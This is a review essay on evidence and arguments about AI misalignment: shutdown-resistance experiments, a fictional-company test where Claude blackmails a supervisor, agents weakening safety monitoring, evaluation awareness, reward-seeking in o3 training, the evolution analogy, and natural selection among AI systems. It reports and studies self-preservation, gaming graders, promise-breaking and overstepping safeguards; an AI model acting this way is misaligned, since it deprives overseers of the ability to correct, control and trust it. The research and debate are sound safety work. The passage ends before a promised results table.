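Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models couldn't tell which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they report on a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times and used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as a failure unless the model complied immediately.

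| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

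The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with no failures in samples of 500 runs. However, zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The bottom row is the best evidence against survival as a final goal. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would have as much reason to resist shutdown after handing in its answers as before. But an agent that wanted only to finish the problems would also comply at that point, because V drops to zero once the task is done. So this result doesn't count against the instrumental argument, which doesn't assume that survival is a final goal.

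The researchers mentioned replacement only after introducing the clearer instructions, which had already removed every failure. Their test therefore showed that the threat of replacement doesn't overcome a clear instruction, but not whether it matters when the instructions are vague.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the ambiguity explanation. It included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the failed runs without advance notice, and in 89% of the smaller number of failed runs with advance notice. In the discussion below the post, a member of the team compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume that the puzzle was to get the key anyway. A less forgiving reader said that if a teacher tells you to take a quiz and to hand over your pen if asked,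 it would be odd to hide the pen.

A critic in the same discussion rejected the "ambiguity" diagnosis, arguing that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with the task but usually give explicit instructions more weight. On this view, developers could fix each bad behaviour by forbidding it, but could never list them all. A member of the team replied that if models reliably obey constraints written in plain language, developers can write general ones, and that this is much safer than dealing with a model whose own goals persist across conversations. The experiment can't settle this, because both sides expect a clearly instructed model to comply. They disagree about whether it would still comply if training had given it strong goals of its own.

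### Replacement in a fictional company

Thorstad describes an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic in which Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. From these, it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. Claude blackmailed the supervisor. Models from other companies sometimes did similar things.

Rates of harmful behavior differed greatly between models and versions of the test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's short post *Teaching Claude why*. In the fuller technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4's average rate was 22% across three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one version of the sabotage test, the model behaved considerably worse when the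 AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

That last result is hard to explain as instrumental reasoning, since a change of name doesn't affect what the AI would gain. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when it had to act as an agent, it relied on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about AIs that turn on their makers.

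Training a model on made-up stories in which AIs behave well significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar scenarios only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which Claude advises users facing their own dilemmas, worked at least as well.

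According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Claude became far more capable over the same period, so greater capability doesn't automatically bring more self-protection. But a perfect score can mislead. Training on scenarios like the test brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Apart from Haiku 4.5, later models did not train on those scenarios, which makes their scores more reassuring. Their training data may still have included descriptions of the test, which has been public since 2025.

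### Self-preservation in the models of 2026

Developers now test for self-preservation before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions. One AI model acts out scenarios from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 with the new model, and another scores the new model's behaviour on several dozen measures, including unprompted self-preservation. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because most scenarios offer no opportunity for any given kind of misbehaviour.

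In the audit, Mythos 5.1 was less willing than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to act without required human approval, but slightly more willing than Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model. It also explored the limits of its permissions slightly less often than Opus 5 when the task gave it no reason to. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish tasks and isn't seeking control for its own sake. Monitoring of real use inside the company supported the same interpretation. The model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and it did so to complete the user's task.

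Google's results are similar. *Gram* (2026), a study of sabotage by AI agents, tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to undermine the people they worked for. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and overeagerness explained many of these cases. OpenAI's incident reports of October 2026 are less comforting because they describe agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring during real work, for reasons OpenAI could not fully explain.

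A growing weakness of all the simulated tests is that models often suspect they are being tested. Claude Mythos Preview privately considered this in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, and especially often in scenarios about shutdown resistance, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports on the audit of the newer Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model with access to readings of the model's internal states concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It reasonably criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

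A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. A reader commenting on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about the Gram study, noted that Gemini models sometimes behaved worse after concluding that the test was of their ability to deceive. Test awareness could therefore hide a disposition to resist shutdown, or produce resistance that would never occur in real use.

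### Telling the explanations apart

These studies suggest four explanations for shutdown resistance. The model may work out that staying on serves its goal, which is instrumental reasoning. It may have a trained habit of pushing past obstacles, whether or not this serves the goal. It may misunderstand which instruction has priority, or it may imitate how AIs and people behave in its training texts. The first explanation covers two very different cases, because the goal could be the task a user has just set or a lasting goal of the model's own.

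The explanations predict different behaviour if researchers change one feature of the scenario at a time and leave the instructions about shutdown vague:

| Explanation | Shutdown comes after the task | A replacement would do the task better | Same facts, less dramatic story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning about the task | Complies | Complies | Still resists |
| Instrumental reasoning about a lasting goal | Resists | Resists, unless the replacement shares the goal | Still resists |
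| Over-persistence | Complies | Resists | Still resists |
| Ambiguous instructions | Complies | Depends on what it thinks the user wants | Resists until someone clarifies |
| Imitation of human text | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Resists less |

In the mathematics test, the three models that DeepMind studied all complied once the task was over, which counts against a lasting goal that favours survival. The remaining explanations are instrumental reasoning about the task, over-persistence and ambiguity. The middle column would distinguish the first two, because a model reasoning about its task should hand over to a better replacement, whereas a model with a habit of persisting would carry on.

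Imitation seems to matter more in the blackmail scenario, since the AI's name and the fictional stories affected how the models behaved. One of DeepMind's readers pointed out that models in that study seemed to resist even without a specific goal, which neither over-persistence nor ambiguous instructions explains well. A University of California study, reported by Fortune (2026), found that models sometimes acted to protect other models from shutdown. Its researchers suggest that the models may have picked up a human reluctance to harm others. The instrumental argument doesn't predict that a model would protect another model unless the other model was useful.

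Resistance to shutdown can do harm under any of these explanations. Even an agent that is only imitating villains from stories in its training data can do damage if it has real tools. But the remedies differ. Clearer instructions should fix ambiguity, and better training data should reduce imitation. A lasting goal that favours survival would be harder to deal with, because the model might follow instructions only while it was too weak to do otherwise. The most useful next experiment may be one that a reader suggested to DeepMind, which is to train a model to have a goal and then test whether it resists shutdown without any conflicting instruction. A member of DeepMind's team expected stronger resistance in that case.

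### From resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that the mathematics test somewhat supports the claim that current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones will too if developers do little about it. As with the instrumental argument, he objects that this doesn't show they would resist shutdown when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. He gives four reasons.

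Nothing of value was at stake when models kept working on math problems after a shutdown warning, and they might still stop if people's lives depended on it. The blackmail scenario partly addresses this objection, since the models there harmed a fictional person, but blackmail is far less harmful than extinction.

Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. The blackmail and sabotage studies weaken this objection, although they measured different behaviour and their results suggest different causes.

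Once the researchers had told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance came largely from Grok 4, one of the thirteen models tested, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks. This is good evidence that developers can avoid the problem. It is less reassuring about the world as a whole, because a catastrophe might require only one careless developer.

Finally, Thorstad points to the DeepMind results, in which clear instructions eliminated resistance even when the models had information that a newer one would replace them. He concludes, sensibly, that developers should word shutdown requests clearly and give reasons for them. But DeepMind doesn't claim that its instructions would work everywhere, and thinks resistance could return in a modified version of the test. The team also improved its wording after Gemini failed. The same wording then worked on two OpenAI models,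 which is encouraging, but operators trying to stop a superintelligence might not get a chance to rephrase the request.

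## Evolution as an analogy for training

Shutdown tests record a model's behaviour but don't show what goals it learned in training. Many critics expect training to instil the wrong goals, and their favourite evidence is human evolution. Evolution shaped human minds by their results, much as developers shape AI by its results, and humans ended up with goals of their own. In this analogy, evolution corresponds to training and humans correspond to the AI. The claim that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves, as they compete for use, is a separate one with different premises.

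### The contraception argument

Evolution favoured human genes that were copied into later generations, but people rarely think about copying their genes. They like sex, sweet food and the approval of their neighbours, which for most of history tended to lead to surviving children. Then they invented contraception, which let them have sex without having children.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote a well-known version of this argument. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* quotes it and argues against it. Soares expects AI to take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly improve and its good behaviour turns out to be shallow. In his analogy, apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they can't reason about their genes. Humans can, but this didn't make them start eating and mating for the sake of their genes.

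One of MIRI's main claims is that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky use evolution to explain why. For example, a taste for sugar helped our ancestors find energy, but people now make sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy.

In premises, the argument runs:

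1. Evolution selected human genes for one result, which was leaving more copies of themselves.
2. The humans it produced want other things, which used to bring that result about.
3. Once humans could change their circumstances, they found ways to get what they want without the result.
4. Training resembles evolution in the relevant way, because it also selects for results and doesn't specify the goals behind them.
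5. So training an AI for one aim may give it other aims, which it will pursue at the expense of the first once it is capable enough to have new options.

Humans are only one example, so they support little more than the "may" in step 5. They show that selecting a mind for its results can produce a mind that wants something other than those results, but not how often this happens or that it must happen. The analogy therefore can't show that safe superintelligence is contradictory or impossible, and bears only on how likely developers are to achieve it.

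### Are humans an evolutionary failure?

Cannell accepts the comparison and thinks it favours the optimists. Human genes now exist in more than 10,000 times as many copies as those of a typical great ape species, and nobody would call an AI project a failure of alignment if it exceeded its makers' hopes by that margin. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of clever species that died out, and we don't. This is weak evidence, because the most likely reason for the missing ruins is that no other species got far enough to leave any.

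Several readers objected that evolution doesn't select for large numbers. One of them, who writes as TekhneMakre, imagined a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. The gene still spreads. If carriers have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, it goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations, even if the species is shrinking. Selection therefore favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. By that standard humans do badly, since many people know they could have more children and decide not to.

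Cannell replied that this standard gives absurd verdicts. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten, and was present in all ten survivors, would get a perfect score. TekhneMakre accepts this, because evolution isn't directed at avoiding extinction. That seems right as biology. Also, if whatever a search found counted as its target, no search could miss. But Cannell's main point doesn't depend on the biology. Someone who fears that misaligned AI will cause human extinction wants to know whether the mismatch ends in disaster, and so far the mismatch between evolution and humans hasn't.

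Another reader pointed out that the world fertility rate, at 2.3 children per woman, is above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable. Many rich countries are well below that, but groups with larger families will make up more of the next generation. Suppose 99% of people belong to groups that shrink by a third each generation (about 1.4 children per woman), and 1% belong to groups that double (about 4.2). If children keep their parents' habits, the total population falls to 36% of its original size after four generations. By the fifth, the large-family groups are a majority, and by the seventh, the population is larger than when it started. In this model, natural selection reverses the population decline caused by contraception in roughly two centuries.

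The repair works only if there is enough time and children inherit the habits. A third reader doubted both conditions, because culture and technology now change much faster than genes. AI developers might be in a worse position than evolution. They can repair a bad result by retraining the system, in far less than two centuries, but only while the system doesn't prevent it.

The best answer to Cannell is that the size of the human population reflects what people did with the technology they had. For nearly all of human history, people who followed their appetites had children whether they planned to or not. (Cannell notes that forms of contraception are at least 5,000 years old, but the early methods were much less reliable.) We can't infer from it what people will do with inventions that completely break the link between following their appetites and having children. If doctors could one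 day move a person's mind into a durable body without any DNA, many people would accept, and human genes might disappear even though everyone involved was happy with the result. Some people would refuse, though, because they want grandchildren. Similarly, an AI's good behavior while it had few options is poor evidence about what it will do when it has many, though it isn't evidence of future betrayal either.

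### Does training work like evolution?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects step 4 in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope points out that evolution selects genomes and leaves most learning to the individual's lifetime. When a generation of animals dies, "all of the accumulated products of within lifetime learning are lost" (quoted in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*), and selection changes only the balance of inherited traits.

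Evolution could adjust what tastes good to a newborn, but it couldn't edit an adult's plans, such as a plan to use contraception. Training is closer to editing. The model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model that produced the answer. Developers can also pause training, examine what the model has learned and change what it is taught next.

Pope also uses this difference to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. Culture let people pass on what they learned, so they could accumulate knowledge that earlier species had lost with each generation. AI training already keeps what is learned, so on this view we shouldn't expect a similar jump from it. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. Some animals do pass on what they learn, as when young songbirds learn their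 songs from adults, so the loss of learning at death can't fully explain why only humans saw such sudden growth in their abilities.

Even if Pope is wrong about the history, the contrast between selecting genomes and adjusting behaviour seriously weakens the analogy. Evolution shaped behaviour very indirectly, so its failure to make people care about their genes is weak evidence about what more direct training can do. But direct training still adjusts a model only according to what the grader scores. The CoinRun agent was adjusted directly at every step of ordinary training, and it still learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. Developers can also correct a model midway only if they notice that something is wrong, and they won't notice if a model with the wrong goal gives the same answers as a model with the right one.

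The analogy also hides an important distinction between two ways training can go wrong. The developers' grader may score something slightly different from what they intended, and the model may learn to pursue something different from what the grader scores. Evolution has no intentions, so it has a counterpart only to the second, a mismatch between what it selects for and what humans want. Researchers can now test which of these happens by running experiments on models at different stages of training, so they don't need to guess from human prehistory.

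### Models that side with the grader

Developers improve their most capable models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether this teaches a model to pursue high scores from the grader instead of what users or developers want, a tendency the paper calls reward-seeking. High scores don't reveal it, because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

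The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbook pages. One copy read that graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

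grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't) − (share of comprehensions when users like them and the grader doesn't).

If the shares were 70% and 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that served its users would have a negative gap. The second authority is needed because a single belief would prove little. A model that had only read that graders like comprehensions might write more of them because it assumed users liked them too, or just because it had been reading about them.

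Telling the model in its instructions what the grader prefers would be easier, but capable models treat such instructions as suspicious. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and submitted the code the user would like.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership more than earlier copies did. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

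Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found it couldn't finish the task without it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
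| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late model already broke its promise at about the same high rate before it had read any of the documents, so believing that graders reward finishing didn't make it dishonest. But it became honest when it believed the grader was rewarding honesty, even though it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

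The method passes some sensible checks. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model, which Redwood thought had learned the habit less thoroughly, showed a much smaller increase. The team also trained three models to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each model's largest gap favoured the group it had been trained to flatter.

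These results come from one company's training run, though, and the upward trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the effect may depend on details of how OpenAI trained o3. The o3 copies also had no safety training, so the results don't describe a model that the public ever used.

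The o3 copies seem to have learned to track what training selected for. A reward-seeking model is like a person who has children on purpose to spread their genes. The contraception argument rests on the observation that people don't do this, so the o3 results don't confirm it. The copies diverged from the developers' intentions because training selected for something other than what the developers intended. This failure has no counterpart in evolution, and it calls for a different remedy, either better graders or training that gets a model to aim for what the grader is meant to measure.

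Reward-seeking also makes good test results harder to trust. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of test runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, 41–51% of Astra's samples included a mention that it might be in a test. Apollo also had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

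### Why a trait spreads during training

If reward-seeking does grow during training, developers need to know what causes it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that breaks down the change in how often a model shows a trait into the training pressures that cause it. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

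Evolutionary biology has a simple equation for the basic process. Let x be the share of attempts in which a model shows some trait, let R₁ be its average reward when it does and R₀ its average reward when it doesn't, and let s be the strength of each training step. Then, for small steps,

change in x ≈ s × x × (1 − x) × (R₁ − R₀).

With s = 1 and a reward advantage of 0.2, a trait that appears in 1% of attempts rises to only about 1.2% after one step, while a trait at 50% rises to 55%. A trait that never appears can't spread, however much reward it would earn. Developers can therefore intervene by making a bad trait rarer before reinforcement learning starts or by removing its reward advantage.

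A small extension shows why variety might matter. Suppose a model can handle a task in two ways, with a habit that suits only that kind of task or by working out what the grader wants, which suits every kind. Both earn the same reward, but the habit starts out 1,000 times more common. Each round of training makes any approach that would have earned the reward 1% more heavily weighted. The habit gains only from rounds on its own kind of task, while reward-seeking also gains from the others, to the extent that the learning carries over. After 1,000 rounds, split evenly among the kinds of task, reward-seeking has the following share:

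| Kinds of task in training | If learning carries over fully | If only 30% carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 95% | 1.9% |

If lessons about graders carry over fully from one task to another, five kinds of task are enough for the rare general strategy to displace the common habits, but with 30% carry-over it stays rare even with a hundred. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis about variety, that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. Applying these models to a real system requires measuring how much a lesson about graders in one task affects its behaviour in another.

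Developers usually make training more varied in the hope that good behaviour will generalise. Variety helps reward-seeking, but it equally helps sincerely trying to do what people intend, which is also a general strategy. The two strategies earn different rewards only when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose that both start out equally common, and that the grader fails to reward the sincere approach in 1% of the 1,000 rounds. Reward-seeking then ends up only 1.1 times as common. If the grader fails in 10% of rounds, the ratio is 2.7, and at 20% it is 7.3. Accurate grading matters more as training gets longer, because each mistake adds to the advantage of reward-seeking.

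Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI have tried to make good traits generalise. They applied reinforcement learning to realistic situations in fields such as health and education, rewarding truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. The training improved results on more than 80% of over 50 alignment benchmarks, which suggests that good traits can spread beyond the training tasks. A model that had only become better at guessing what graders like might improve on many of the same benchmarks, so the natural next step is to measure the grader gap of these models too.

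## Natural selection among AI systems

Training selects among the behaviours of a single model. Once many AI systems exist, people also select among the systems, by copying and continuing to use some and abandoning the rest. The claim is that natural selection will act on AI systems literally, as it does on finches. If the systems that spread fastest are also the hardest to switch off, the population could become less safe even though no developer wanted that.

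### Three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes. Individuals in a population differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. When all three hold, the kinds that leave more offspring become more common.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance, and differences in how widely variants spread. Companies and armies want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds. Developers reuse the designs and data of successful models and imitate their rivals, so new models resemble old ones. People also adopt some models far more widely than others.

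Hendrycks says that web browsers also meet the conditions for natural selection. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its successor on the same technology as its rival Chrome. Few people think this made browsers dangerous, so meeting the conditions is weak evidence of danger. Hendrycks writes that the conditions make the risk from AI "a question of degree". The risk depends on how strong the selection is and which traits it favours.

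### How fast a trait spreads

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict an AI catastrophe to produce a formal model of how it would happen, as climate scientists do for warming. For natural selection, part of such a model already exists. The Price equation, named after George Price, gives the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

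Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference in z between a system and its copies. The first term measures selection, and is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures how the trait changes during copying.

Suppose 10% of systems resist replacement, and people make 1.2 copies of each of these for every copy they make of an ordinary one. Let z be 1 for a system that resists and 0 for one that doesn't. Then w̄ is 1.02 and the covariance is 0.018, so the first term is about 1.8 percentage points. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero and the share of resisting systems rises from 10% to 11.8% in one generation. It passes half in the 13th generation, which takes just over three years for a company that replaces its models every three months.

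But developers can retrain each new copy of a model. Suppose this removes the trait from a fraction m of the copies that would have had it. A rare trait then multiplies by about 1.2 × (1 − m) per generation, so it declines if m is greater than 1/6.

| Resisting copies that retraining fixes | Share after 1 generation | After 12 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 49.8% | Nearly all |
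| 10% | 10.6% | 18% | 40% |
| 20% | 9.4% | 5% | Dies out |
| 50% | 5.9% | 0.02% | Dies out |

In the table, developers can beat a 20% copying advantage even with retraining that fails four times out of five, but it assumes that all resisting systems are equally easy to fix. Suppose one system in 1,000 has a version of the trait that retraining never removes, because it doesn't show up in the developers' tests. That version makes up more than half of the population by the 38th generation, even if developers completely eliminate the visible version. It must still affect behaviour somewhere, or it wouldn't lead to extra copies, so developers who also watch how people use their models would have another chance to catch it.

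This model's weakness is that its numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the copying advantage of shutdown resistance in real AI products, or shown that there is one, so the model meets only half of Cowen's demand.

### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks's argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish variants, except in special circumstances.
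3. Those circumstances won't hold between humans and advanced AI.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will make this selection strong and weaken human control over it.
5. So the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it to. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mothers then mate again sooner, so males that do this leave more cubs, even though they aren't planning to spread their genes.

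Hendrycks compares two AI systems, one that is easy to turn off and one so entangled in a company's daily operations that removing it would be disruptive. The company is more likely to replace the first, even if nobody planned to make the second hard to remove. Users' affection can also make a system harder to remove. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who liked its warm manner protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers.

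Hendrycks also expects AIs with weak constraints to outcompete AIs with strong ones. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything open to an AI that must never break it, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. This is an advantage only if breaking the law is profitable. If an illegal shortcut earns 5 and the fine is 100, the shortcut loses money on average once the authorities catch more than one offender in twenty. A system's fitness therefore depends on its surroundings, including how well the law is enforced.

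Animals are often kind to each other, and step 3 depends on why. One reason is kinship. A gene that makes an animal help a relative tends to spread if r × B > C, where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the loss to the helper, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss. Between a human and an AI r is effectively zero, so no benefit is large enough. Hendrycks remarks that we are far more closely related to cows, and we wouldn't like AI to treat us as we treat cows. But two copies of the same model are like identical twins, so kin selection could make AI systems generous to each other and indifferent to us.

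Another reason is reciprocity. Animals and people do favours for those who may return them, or to build a reputation that brings favours from others. Hendrycks expects reciprocity to fail once AI is so capable that humans have little to offer in return, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. That seems right for an AI that can run the whole economy without us. Until then, people have a great deal to offer because they own the chips and the power stations.

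Groups of cooperators can also outcompete groups of cheats. But Hendrycks argues that if humans slow a group down, AI-only groups will beat groups that include humans. He doesn't rely on AI becoming more moral as it becomes wiser either. That would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans when AI applies them, and that an AI would act on.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the case. Hendrycks's evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as developers pursued performance. Engineers could read the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whereas nobody fully understands a modern language model. This is a real loss, but it shows that developers will give up transparency for ability, not that they are losing control over which models get copied. Hendrycks also thinks people can counteract selection with better training incentives,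 an artificial "conscience" that blocks harmful actions, and regulation. He expects each to have gaps, but hopes that combining them will leave fewer.

### Dogs and wolves

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, and point out that dogs do too. Dogs differ, resemble their parents and leave different numbers of puppies. But people decided which dogs would breed, and often killed the ones that attacked humans, which produced many meek and obedient breeds.

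Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two senses of natural selection. Lewontin's broad sense includes domestication, in which humans decide which variants reproduce. The narrow sense covers only blind selection, which nobody directs. Hendrycks uses the broad sense to show that natural selection acts on AI, but then predicts selfishness from what blind selection has produced. In an appendix, he defends ignoring the difference on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs either way, but argue that which traits spread depends on whether the selection is blind or directed by humans.

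This criticism succeeds, so steps 1 and 2 support the conclusion only if step 4 shows that competition makes selection blind or makes it favour the same traits as blind selection does. At present, humans decide which models to train, release and withdraw, as OpenAI did when it developed GPT-5 to succeed GPT-4.

Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI to kill. Boudry and Friederich argue only that the outcome of domestication depends on what the breeders want.

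In a market, customers, companies and regulators play the role of breeders. Boudry and Friederich give aviation as an example of fierce competition making a technology safer. Passengers want to fly safely, so an airline with a poor safety record loses business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although some early critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

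The comparison holds only where the people who choose a product also suffer from its faults and can recognise them. A plane crash is obvious to everyone, but an AI system that misleads its users may never be found out, and one that harms strangers may have no consequences for its owner. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is more opaque than a reactor and can fail in many more ways, but they reply that breeders produced docile dogs despite knowing nothing about genes for thousands of years.

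A sufficiently intelligent system might also pretend to have the traits its breeders want. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. That is a fair point about origins, but selection needs only a few selfish systems to start, and training could produce them by accident. The copies of o3 that sided with their grader learned to do so without any selection among rival products.

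Boudry and Friederich's disagreement with Hendrycks is also conditional. They expect AI systems to become selfish, aggressive and a grave danger to society if the systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources over many generations. Even then, they think a superintelligence might plan its own development rather than leave it to blind selection.

### What exactly gets selected?

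The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that AI development selects whole systems. An animal must stay alive to pass on its genes, through an unbroken chain of copying that goes back billions of years, so self-preservation underlies everything else it does. Drexler argues in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* that machine learning instead selects parameters (the numbers inside a model), architectures and training procedures for their performance on tasks people care about.

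Whether selection favours resistance to shutdown depends on what is being shut down. A popular model may run as a million separate copies, each of which handles one conversation and stops. A copy that prolonged its conversation would not increase the number of future copies, so in the Price equation the covariance between resisting this kind of shutdown and being copied is about zero. Resisting the retirement of the whole model, however, can affect how long people go on copying it. Selection could therefore favour models that make customers dependent on them without favouring models that prolong each conversation.

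Drexler also observes that a modern AI "system" may be dozens of specialised models that people call up for brief tasks, with no lasting entity to protect. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will have an animal's instincts, but it doesn't rule out harmful selection. Genes are also parts of a larger system, and selection among them produced selfish animals, mostly because the genes in one body depend on that body to reproduce. The parts of an AI system don't usually depend on the whole in this way. But a company that gives an agent a permanent memory, a budget and the power to start further agents is building something closer to a body.

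### Models that compete for customers and votes

If markets select AI systems the way breeders select dogs, competing for customers should make AI more honest, at least where customers value honesty. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested something close to this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each task had 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing.

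Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose which of the competing messages they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winners. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The models had instructions to stay truthful in both versions. Another AI model then checked the messages for false or harmful content, and human reviewers checked that model's accuracy.

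These are the results for the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had not made the model more persuasive.

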